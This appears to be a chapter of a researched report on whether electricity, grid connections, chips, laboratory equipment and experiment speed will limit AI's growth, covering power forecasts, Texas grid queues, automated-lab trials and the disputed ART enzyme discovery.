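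Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, made a bolder forecast in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected the largest training cluster to need about 1 gigawatt in 2026, 10 in 2028 and 100 in 2030, when it would use more than a fifth of current American electricity production. He already called power "the binding constraint", but thought natural gas could solve this. By his figures, 40 drilling rigs could sink the 1,200 wells for a 100-gigawatt cluster in ten months. The power plants would cost about $100 billion, and efficient gas plants take about two years to build. He thought the real barriers were climate commitments and regulation.

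### The forecasts against the record

Aschenbrenner's figure for 2026 was almost exactly right. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle's computing hardware at about 1,037 MW in November, ahead of September's leader, Colossus 2, at 946 MW. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. His figure for 2028 looks much too high. The largest site planned for that year, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, would have 2,263 MW, and the five largest planned sites together would have about 9,100 MW, less than the single cluster he projected. Epoch AI counts only projects already under construction, so a few more could still appear.

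Epoch AI's forecast for total capacity was too low. Its central estimate had AI data centres in North America growing by 47% a year from 3 GW at the end of 2023, which gives about 9.5 GW by the end of 2026. The 93 purpose-built AI sites that the International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks worldwide had reached 17 GW by September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that the United States had almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. The same share of 17 GW would be nearly 13 GW, not counting smaller sites.

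Both forecasts underestimated how much chip supply would constrain AI. Epoch AI assumed that data-centre processors would take about 20% of leading-edge wafers through 2030. Based on the rough count of EUV machines, AI may have passed that share in 2026. Aschenbrenner called chips a smaller constraint than power, although his projection for 2030 required four times TSMC's 2024 leading-edge output.

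Aschenbrenner was also too optimistic about gas plants. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach credits him with seeing the power shortage early but reports that lead times for the largest gas turbines reached six years. Drillers could have finished their wells years before the turbines arrived.

### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to an IEA estimate reported in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. In April 2025, IEA's *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres* projected 945 TWh for 2030, slightly more than Japan uses. IEA's later *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* put use in 2025 at 485 TWh and projected 950 TWh for 2030. By November 2026 the projection for 2030 was 1,000 TWh.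 It has changed little while investment has risen sharply, because the IEA expects shortages of chips and power equipment to slow construction.

Using 485 TWh over a year means an average draw of about 55 GW. The world's data centres have a capacity of 120 GW, and the IEA expects another 120 GW by 2030 (TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*). Data centres therefore use, on average, a little under half of their current capacity. Operators fill new buildings with servers gradually, and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first.

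The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, an increase of about 25% a year. Epoch AI found in 2024 that AI chips had been delivering about 28% more computation per watt each year. Together, these rates would let AI computing power grow by about 60% a year (1.25 × 1.28 ≈ 1.6), far below its recent pace of 2.5-fold a year. The supply of new computing power would grow at a similar rate, 54% a year, once AI chips can't take a larger share of the fabs. The two estimates are not independent, because the IEA already allows for the chip shortage. For the 2.5-fold pace to last until 2030, data centres would need far more electricity than the IEA expects, or efficiency would have to improve much faster.

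### Why power arrives late

A developer who wants a gigawatt from the grid first asks the grid operator for a connection. The operator has to check whether the power plants and lines could serve the new site in the hour of highest demand each year, and each project it approves affects whether they could serve the next one. If the lines can't carry enough power, somebody has to build new ones. The site also needs transformers, which lower the voltage of the lines to a level the equipment can use, and switchgear, which cuts the current when something fails.

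| Item | Typical wait in the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New transmission line | About 10 years | Epoch AI, 2024 |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | About 5 years | Epoch AI, 2024 |
| Large gas turbine | Deliveries stretch to 2029, with waits of up to 6 years | Saville; Dubach |
| Transformer for a power plant | 144 weeks | Saville |
| Large transformer for the grid | 128 weeks | Saville |
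| Switchgear | More than 44 weeks | Saville |
| Data-centre building | 12 to 18 months | Saville |

Many of these estimated waits come from *The Physical Cliff* (Saville, 2026), an essay that argues forcefully for physical limits. Theo Saville runs a company that sells AI for machining, so he has an interest in persuading people that manufacturing is too slow. He also describes a rise in technology companies' spending from $350 billion to $600 billion as 36%, when it is 71%. But his explanation of the wait for transformers is detailed and plausible. The core needs steel whose crystals all point the same way, only one American company makes it, and a new production line takes three to five years. Workers then wind the copper by hand, which takes weeks, and testing takes another two to four weeks.

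A 100 MW campus needs two to four of the largest transformers, according to Saville, so a gigawatt campus would need 20 to 40. Manufacturers have announced about $1.8 billion of new North American factories since 2023 and expect to open the main ones in 2027 and 2028. The Information reports that long order books are allowing makers of power equipment to expand. The transformer shortage looks temporary, but it could easily outlast the first years of a very capable AI.

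Developers lengthen grid queues by asking for far more power than they will use. Many apply in several places and build in one, and grid operators can't easily tell which requests are real. The IEA counts more than 2,500 GW of power plants, storage and large consumers waiting for connections worldwide, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). That is about twice the combined capacity of all power plants in the United States.

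By August 2026, more than 1,800 projects had asked to connect to Texas's main grid. They requested 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, while the grid's record demand was 91 GW (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue. The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving the start-up of data centres of 75 MW or more and delayed its first group study of large users, called Batch Zero (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). To enter that study, most developers had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt (Mondaq, 2026, *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections*). For a one-gigawatt site, this comes to $50 million, a tiny part of the site's cost.

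In September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. The state resumed them in mid-November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the freeze on connections. ERCOT has to report on the audit by 10 December. It has provisionally put 66.4 GW in the top tier and excluded 302.2 GW from the study. Most of the queue may therefore never be built, but the top-tier projects alone would use nearly three quarters as much power as Texas did in its record hour.

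Some of the resistance is local. The board of Loudoun County, in the Northern Virginia region where Epoch AI found the country's largest concentration of data centres, voted in September to pause new applications (DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*). Residents elsewhere object to higher electricity bills and environmental effects. A superhuman AI could probably finish ERCOT's studies in a few hours and find spare capacity that human planners miss. It could also design a better transformer, but factory workers would still have to build and test it, and a county board could still refuse to approve a data centre.

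### Power or chips?

In 2025 Epoch AI still expected power to be the harder limit. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, it projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 GW. It thought developers could probably get the chips and money for it, but perhaps not the power. Saville went further in March 2026, arguing that electrical equipment, not chip supply, determines when a data centre opens.

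If electricity were already a tighter limit than chip supply everywhere, finished chips would be piling up in warehouses. About 20% to 40% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running, but delivery and installation could explain much of that gap. Total sales were tripling in a year, so the gap meant a delay of only two to six months between sale and use.

This doesn't prove that power is plentiful, because companies may order chips only after they have found a site with power. The memory market is better evidence, since SK Hynix's customers would have little reason to sign long contracts for memory if they couldn't power the processors that use it. The rising hourly price of renting an AI processor is consistent with a shortage of either memory or power, because a rented processor needs both.

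Chips therefore seem to limit the world total in 2026, while power shortages delay particular sites and determine where the chips go. A company that can't get a grid connection in Texas can send its processors to another state or country. Electricity is also plentiful worldwide. The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, expects the world to add about 12,000 GW of generating capacity in the next decade, a hundred times the 120 GW of new data centres that the agency expects by 2030. Much of that capacity will be solar, which will produce far less than its rated power, but data centres would still need only a small part of the output.

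Electricity could replace chips as the global limit on AI if chip supply catches up. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists chip or energy bottlenecks among the most credible reasons AI's growth might slow before 2030.

### What a delay costs

AI companies have good reason to pay for a way round the queue, because electricity is a small part of their costs. Take the one-gigawatt data centre from the earlier example, with its 83,000 servers at $425,000 each, and assume that the equipment lasts four years:

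83,000 × $425,000 ≈ $35 billion, or about $8.8 billion a year

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × $100 per MWh ≈ $0.9 billion a year for electricity

The total is about $9.7 billion a year. Doubling the price of electricity would raise it by only 9%, to about $10.6 billion. These figures leave out staff, interest and repairs, which would make electricity's share even smaller. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* similarly puts power generation at about 7% of a data centre's cost.

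Electricity's share of the cost should rise over time. Epoch AI found that computation per dollar of chips doubles every two years, while computation per watt doubles only every three. A dollar's worth of chips would therefore need about twice as much power in 2030 as in 2024. Doubling the price of electricity in 2030 would raise the total cost by about 17%, which a profitable AI company could still afford.

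Waiting for power costs an AI company far more than the electricity itself. SemiAnalysis estimates that an AI cloud can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, a six-month delay would lose $5 billion to $6 billion in revenue per gigawatt, enough to pay the electricity bill for about six years. The loss is smaller if the company hasn't yet bought the chips, but it would still pay twice the usual price to get power half a year sooner.

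A buyer can pay to move up the queue for turbines, but somebody else then waits longer. Shortening everyone's wait requires new factories. The three largest turbine makers expect to sell about 100 GW of gas turbines over five years for $100 billion, while they invest about $5 billion a year across all their divisions. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, if technology companies paid $200 billion instead, the extra money would cover 20 years of that investment. This strongly suggests that turbine makers could afford to expand. But the factories would still take years to build, and the makers might prefer to keep the money if they expect the boom to end. Paying more also wouldn't exempt a developer from transmission permits or from decisions by the governor of Texas.

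### Gas turbines beside the servers

The quickest workaround so far is for a company to generate its own power. Musk's xAI built a cluster of 100,000 processors in four months by using gas turbines and engines that came on trucks. It later installed more than 500 MW of turbines near its data centres, according to SemiAnalysis. Small machines like these usually burn more fuel per unit of electricity than a large power plant, but fuel is cheap compared with the cost of idle chips.

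Other developers want to do the same on a much larger scale. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that the biggest projects proposed in 2025 were AI campuses of several gigawatts with their own power supplies, separate from the grid. In Texas, a site that relies entirely on its own generators may escape the pause, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

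Gas plants for data centres are being built much more slowly than the announcements suggest. By August 2026 companies were planning about 180 GW of American gas plants connected with data centres. Earlier that year the IEA checked on-site gas projects by satellite and found that only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building. It expected 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

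A site without a grid connection also needs spare turbines, because some will always be broken or under repair. An AI data centre's demand can also swing by more than half of its rated power within a second, which makes it unusually hard for generators to follow. The IEA calculates that developers must install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs. At Aschenbrenner's price of about $1 billion per gigawatt, the power plant for a one-gigawatt site would cost $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, at most 5% of the cost of the servers. But it would take 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines from a market already short of them. If the three big makers delivered 20 GW a year, all of it to data centres, that would support only about 12 to 15 GW of new sites a year.

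### Solar power, batteries and flexible demand

Epoch AI found that developers can build a solar farm in under two years, and it needs no turbine. But keeping a data centre running on solar power at night is difficult. If the panels produce a quarter of their rated power on average, a 1 GW site needs at least 4 GW of them. Sixteen hours of storage would take 16 GWh of batteries, and a week of cloud would require a backup. Sunlight won't run short, since covering the Earth with the best laboratory cells could supply about a thousand times the energy that people used in 2020, according to a calculation published that year on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium.

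Technology companies are buying solar power. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* estimates that they signed about 40% of that year's corporate contracts for renewable electricity. But most data centres still prefer a grid connection, and a contract with a distant solar farm doesn't provide one. The IEA expects American data centres to get about 60% of their electricity from gas in 2030, and those in the European Union to get about 70% from renewables. Nuclear power is further behind. Data-centre operators have signed agreements for 45 GW of small reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, but these agreements are conditional.

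Making data centres' demand flexible could be quicker than building any new power plant. Utilities build the grid for its busiest hours, so it has spare capacity the rest of the year. American power plants could produce about 1,200 GW in 2023 but averaged 477 GW, though part of the difference is wind and solar capacity that can't run on demand. A data centre that agreed to switch off or use its own batteries during the busiest hours might be able to connect without waiting for new lines.

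Shutting down completely for 1% of the year, or 88 hours, would cost a one-gigawatt site about $100 million to $120 million in revenue at SemiAnalysis's rate. Waiting a year for a full connection would cost a hundred times as much. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and answering users each account for about a third of AI's power demand, so most of the work could pause for a few hours without customers noticing.

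Flexible connections look like the cheapest workaround, but they have made less visible progress than gas. The IEA still lists them among the measures that grid operators could explore. They help only if the operator offers them and trusts the data centre to switch off when asked. Batteries should make that easier. The IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, mainly to smooth sudden swings in their load.

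### Data centres in orbit

Some companies propose to avoid the grid by putting processors on satellites. In a suitable orbit the sun shines almost all the time, so the satellites would need few batteries, and they would not need planning approval from county boards. Sunlight there delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels that convert a fifth of it would have to cover nearly 4 square kilometres to generate one gigawatt. The satellites would also need very large radiators, because there is no air or water in a vacuum to carry the heat away.

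Cost counts against putting data centres in orbit. Electricity makes up only about 9% of the cost of a gigawatt of data centre capacity on the ground, so even free power could save no more than that, and the saving would have to cover the launches, panels and radiators. Technicians also couldn't easily replace failed processors. Orbit would make sense only if permits and grid queues became so slow that companies could launch a gigawatt sooner than they could connect one on the ground. If chips remain a tighter limit than electricity, companies could use the same processors on the ground instead.

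## 2024 to 2026: laboratories, equipment and the pace of experiments

Chips and electricity determine how much AI a customer can rent, but what the AI achieves in medicine or materials science also depends on the speed of experiments. Kelly made this point in 2008. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei agreed that experiments would hold back even a brilliant AI, but he still expected it to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

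Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells AI, so he has a financial interest in such forecasts. But he has worked in biology and neuroscience, and a sceptic could use his account of the limits almost unchanged.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal return. Amodei's example is an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots. He proposed asking the same about intelligence: how much would being smarter help with a task, and how soon? The AI he had in mind would be smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields. Millions of copies would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, and they could direct people or control laboratory equipment through a computer. He listed five things that would still limit them:

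- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and many experiments can't begin until an earlier one has finished.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so tiny errors grow exponentially and even a huge increase in computing power extends a prediction only slightly.
- Laws, habits and governments slow things down, as the rules for clinical trials do.
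- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expected AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. It might develop cell tests to replace slow animal experiments, or help build a bigger particle accelerator.

He based his case for a large speed-up in biology on a guess that researchers make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. He thought that many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, often in cheap projects that nobody expected much from. Many could also have come years earlier. Scientists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR gene editing since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

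The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Researchers noticed the unusual repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987, but no experiment showed that they belong to an immune system until 2007. Researchers first had to sequence enough viruses to notice that the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA. Smarter scientists might have saved some of the 25 years, but they would still have needed the data.

Amodei was very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he was open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, which is at least as fast on average. The two views are consistent because any research programme has a minimum delay while experiments run and equipment gets built. A one-year programme may end before the first results are in, but over ten years the delay matters much less, and thousands of projects can run at the same time.

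Clinical trials add to the delay. Amodei blamed much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, since it takes a huge trial to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thought two months would have been enough. If an excellent drug took a year from start to finish, researchers could fit several attempts into his five to ten years. Results are harder to confirm for ageing. He predicted that AI might double the human lifespan in that time, but added in a footnote, largely in agreement with Kelly, that people might not know yet whether it had.

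### Amdahl's law at the laboratory bench

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a program will run when they speed up only part of it. It works equally well for a research project:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ k)

Here f is the share of the time that nobody can shorten, and k is how many times faster everything else becomes. Suppose bench work that can't be hurried takes up 40% of a project. If AI does the rest ten times faster, the whole project goes 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the project would go only 2.5 times faster. A single project can go ten times faster, as Amodei expects for biology as a whole, only if the part that nobody can shorten takes up no more than 10% of the original time.

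The 40% can change, however. Imagine a 40-week project with 24 weeks of planning and analysis and 16 weeks at the bench, in eight rounds of two weeks each. The table shows what might happen if AI made the planning and analysis instant and then reduced the number of rounds that have to follow one another:

| Change, added to those above | Consecutive rounds | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
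| None | 8 | 40 weeks | 1 |
| Planning and analysis take no time | 8 | 16 weeks | 2.5 |
| Rounds run in pairs, side by side | 4 | 8 weeks | 5 |
| Better-chosen experiments halve the rounds | 2 | 4 weeks | 10 |
| A simulation replaces one round | 1 | 2 weeks | 20 |

Each of these savings can fail. Rounds can run side by side only if none depends on another's result, and running two at once takes twice the equipment. Choosing better experiments requires knowing roughly which ones will be informative, and in a field with little data even a very intelligent researcher may have to guess. Simulations need data too, because somebody has to measure how real cells behave before a program can imitate them. As Kelly pointed out, somebody also has to check simulations against real experiments, so the last round is the hardest to remove, as it is in chip factories.

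Amdahl's law limits how soon one project can finish, but not how many projects can run at once. A field with ten times as many researchers and laboratories could finish ten times as many projects a year, even if each took as long as before. Amodei's forecast relies heavily on this, since he thinks most major discoveries don't depend on one another. A field could reach his tenfold speed-up by running four times as many projects at once, each 2.5 times as fast. AI can supply the extra researchers, but somebody still has to build and equip the laboratories.

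### Robots at the bench

A 2023 experiment made it seem that robots might supply much of the extra laboratory work, but its results were soon disputed. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, ran for 17 days, mixing and heating powders following recipes chosen by software. Its creators reported that it had made 41 new compounds of the 58 it attempted. A few months later, a group that included the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the results and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. They argued that the software had misread the X-ray patterns used to identify compounds, and that many of the products were known materials whose atoms were in a less orderly arrangement than predicted. The creators defended the laboratory as a demonstration of automation. Even on the critics' account, the robots made dozens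 of samples quickly, but the laboratory had trouble identifying them.

Smith, Wong and colleagues later avoided that problem by choosing a result that is easy to measure. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, they connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory in Boston. They wanted to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells.

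In each round, GPT-5 designed mixtures for plates with 384 tiny wells, and a program rejected any design that the laboratory couldn't carry out. Robots filled the wells, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured how brightly each mixture glowed. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next round. Each plate tested 78 mixtures, four times each.

Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Only two plates had basic design errors. In one, a unit conversion mistake filled the wells with nothing but two sugars.

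It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. The biggest jump came in the fourth round, when Smith and colleagues gave the model internet access, analysis software and a paper describing the earlier recipe. They had also just improved the DNA and bacterial extract used in every mixture. The earlier recipe's cost comes from its inventors' reported figures, not from a new test with the improved ingredients. Smith and colleagues also tried one of the best new recipes on twelve other proteins, and only six appeared clearly in a standard test.

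The experiment gives some evidence on how many rounds of testing an AI needs before its designs work, a question Hanson and Yudkowsky couldn't settle in 2008. GPT-5's first designs, made without any results to learn from, did not match the best earlier recipe. It first beat that recipe's result in 384-well plates in the fourth round, after the laboratory had tested more than 12,000 mixtures. In the first three rounds, a second AI acting as a senior scientist scored the designs before they were tested, but its scores did not clearly distinguish the better ones. A superhuman AI might need far fewer attempts, but GPT-5 could not beat the earlier recipe by reasoning alone, even though adjusting a recipe is a narrow problem.

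How much of the six months did the chemistry itself require? If the plates in each round could all have run at once, the unavoidable waiting would have been short:

6 rounds × 20 hours = 120 hours, or 5 days

5 days ÷ about 180 days ≈ 3%

By Amdahl's law, removing every other delay would have made the project about 36 times faster. That is too optimistic, because people also had to grow bacteria, order ingredients and prepare DNA, and these jobs have their own delays. The work still sped up with practice. The first three rounds took four months and the last three took two, with about 240 plates in each half. An estimate of 40% for the share that nobody can shorten looks far too high for this kind of problem, though it may be too low for a drug that patients must take for years.

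### Who owns the incubators

Running all the plates at once would have taken far more equipment than Ginkgo had. When the laboratory was busy, plates sometimes waited in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. Smith and colleagues put some plates through a different process that lasted six hours, depending on which incubator was free. So a shortage of machine time was already changing the experiments, even though only one AI model was designing them.

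The project used instruments from at least nine manufacturers, including dispensers, incubators, plate readers and a machine for breaking open cells. This supply chain looks easier to expand than the one for chips, because the two kinds of incubator could do similar jobs, as could the two kinds of plate reader, whereas only ASML makes EUV machines. Ginkgo also mounts each instrument on a standard cart with its own robotic arm, so it can add instruments one at a time. But if Amodei's tenfold speed-up required ten times as many experiments, laboratories would have to expand their capacity by about 58% a year to get there in five years. The required rate would depend on how well the experiments were chosen.

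More robots would not remove the need for supplies. Smith and colleagues write that reagents and disposable materials, not staff, account for most of the cost of an automated laboratory. An AI will also have to wait for someone to make any ingredient it proposes that nobody sells yet. GPT-5 proposed several enzymes that might have made the protein more cheaply, but the team left out most of them because they weren't on sale.

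People also did more of the work than the word "autonomous" suggests. They prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote all the instructions that the robots followed. When some ingredients formed solid lumps or dispensed unevenly, people tested new solutions by hand. Small problems like these take up much of a working scientist's day, and robots are still bad at handling them. Yuval Elani, a biochemical technology researcher at Imperial College London, told CNN that a good student does such one-off tasks almost by instinct and that automation isn't "really close" (Scripps News, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

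### People as the hands

An AI without robots can still tell people what to do. Amodei compared this to a professor who directs graduate students. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a randomized trial whether it also works for people with no training. The 153 participants, who were mostly undergraduates and had little laboratory experience, were given eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025.

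The AI made no clear difference to how many people finished the main sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with AI also succeeded at this about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

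Because so few people finished, partial progress is more informative. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group got through 21 of them. The AI seems to have helped people start and make progress, but not finish. People with AI came to think it had helped them less than they had first thought, while people without it increasingly believed they were missing out. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like.

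These results apply to models from mid-2025, which gave some wrong technical answers that a better model would avoid. A superhuman AI that watched through a camera might teach much faster. But the trial gives reason not to assume that an AI's knowledge immediately makes its user skilled with laboratory equipment. The trial has little bearing on Amodei's forecast, because a pharmaceutical company would have its own trained staff carry out the AI's plans.

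### An enzyme found in 21 hours

Anthropic hired experienced biologists for the laboratory it formed in the spring of 2026. On 23 September, it announced an early result in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The company had asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 Claude agents went through more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that the agents narrowed the field to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20.

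One agent found evenly spaced repeats in the DNA beside an enzyme gene in viruses that infect bacteria. It identified their resemblance to CRISPR, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Anthropic named the system ART. Researchers already knew of the enzyme, and The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* that the company's claim concerned the repeats and a neighbouring protein whose function is unknown.

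Anthropic estimates that an expert would have needed weeks or months for the same search. If that means four weeks to three months, the agents were roughly 30 to 100 times faster. They also used little computing power. Goel puts the total at 210 million tokens, which is about a thousand per enzyme, or a page or two of text.

Human scientists did all the laboratory work after the search, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reported. In their first experiments, they found that the repeats produce a series of short RNA molecules, as the repeats in CRISPR do. They had not established what ART does or whether it can edit genes. An instant database search by Claude would have saved less than a day. Gustavo Sudre, who studies AI and the brain at King's College London, told CNN that most of the work comes after finding an interesting pattern,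 in turning it into useful knowledge.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his unpublished doctoral research described essentially the same finding. He had used Claude extensively and had shown it drafts of his dissertation. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported his doubts about Anthropic's claim of independence. Mestre told CNN that he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought information from his research might have reached the model in training, but found it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists had known more and guided the search more closely than "autonomous discovery" implies.

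NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic has said it did not train the model on users' conversations. The article found no established evidence that the company had used Mestre's work. Amodei also acknowledged that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. If the Copenhagen group found ART first, ART is a poor example of AI finding something that people had missed, though it would still be an example of AI doing the search quickly.

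Another scientist, Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He thinks AI is good at looking for a needle in a haystack when experts direct it. That skill is valuable when the data already exist. Yudkowsky suspected in 2008 that existing data contained undiscovered answers, and DNA databases are a good place to look for them. But Anthropic could not learn from the databases what its new system does.

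### Mathematics without a laboratory

Mathematicians seldom have to wait for an experiment. An AI can propose a proof, look for mistakes and try again without a laboratory, and computers can check proofs written in a suitable formal language. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problems in between and reduced their number from 50 to 43, but these changes can't plausibly explain most of the rise.

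Biology has no comparable record. In *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), which announced the work with Ginkgo, OpenAI noted that people can often evaluate ideas in mathematics and physics without touching the physical world, whereas progress in biology "runs through the lab". OpenAI argued that the bottleneck in much of life science is repeating the cycle of experiment and revision, which automated laboratories could speed up.

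The comparison may exaggerate the effect of slow experiments. A computer can check answers to FrontierMath problems, but nobody can write an answer key for a disease that nobody understands. AI developers also have an enormous supply of practice problems in mathematics, so a model can learn from millions of attempts. If practice explains the difference, a lack of experiments could hold back the AI itself as well as the people who use it.

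### Can an AI become superhuman without practice?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, published in May 2026, the writer Tom Reed disputes the idea that AI which automates AI research will soon become superhuman at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed argues that an AI that improved itself against tests inside a data centre would get better at the tests without getting equally good at the work those tests are meant to measure.

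Reed starts from the claim that AI systems get good at what they practise. Developers have plenty of material for programming, because code is both the work and a record of it. For most other jobs, they have only descriptions and advice. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude has learned from strategy guides to write persuasively about the board game Dominion, but in his experience it does not play the game well.

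Reed argues that even a better algorithm, one that could learn from much less data, as people do, wouldn't help when the relevant data doesn't exist. He is also sceptical of simulations, because nobody can fully predict what customers will want when some of their preferences become known only as they choose between real products. He adds that a developer can't easily judge whether a new method of learning on the job is any good without a varied set of real jobs to test it on. He concludes that AI will have to go through slow and expensive use in the economy before it can surpass people at most things.

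Reed warns that some of his claims are bombastic, and his central claim depends on how well skills transfer between tasks. If practice at mathematics and programming makes a model better at planning experiments, developers will need less practice data for biology. Reed says he has seen no compelling evidence that skills learned through the current training method transfer this well. But people have surpassed their teachers after only a few years of practice in a field, so a very good learner could need little practice.

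An AI can also gain experience faster than any person, because its copies could pool what they learn. A million copies working for one day would accumulate about 2,700 years of experience. This is a strong reply to Reed where results arrive quickly, as in sales or customer service, but a much weaker one where they arrive slowly, since a million copies that each start a five-year study must all wait five years.

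Reed criticises the idea of an AI that improves in isolation. An AI that customers rent already works in the economy and could learn from every job it does, if the companies that own the data agreed to share it. Reed thinks this gives those companies more power than they realise. He also suggests that an AI developer could avoid asking them by entering their industries itself. Anthropic's laboratory is a small example, since the company can now generate its own biological data and train Claude on the results, but only as fast as its scientists can run the experiments.

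## 2025 to 2026: can better software stand in for more chips?

A developer can test a new way of training a model with only chips and electricity, so AI research doesn't need laboratory equipment such as incubators. Forecasts of very fast change often depend on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI would take over this research and a shortage of chip factories would hardly matter.

### More from the same chips

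A model's software includes its design, training method and training data. Researchers usually measure progress in software by how much the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year. If better software halves the computation needed, a developer with a fixed stock of chips can train as if it had twice as many.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of the yearly gain from better software that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Researcher Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold. The computing power that chip companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so software may well have contributed more than chips.

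The range is so wide partly because developers seldom publish how much computation they use, and because tests of ability soon become too easy to show a long trend. The estimates also depend on assumptions. Ho once assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill replied that this could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

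Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a tenfold gain every year. At that rate, the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a millionfold gain, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Better training data probably explains much of the difference. Some designs also bring larger gains in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend held up to 10²³ operations, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

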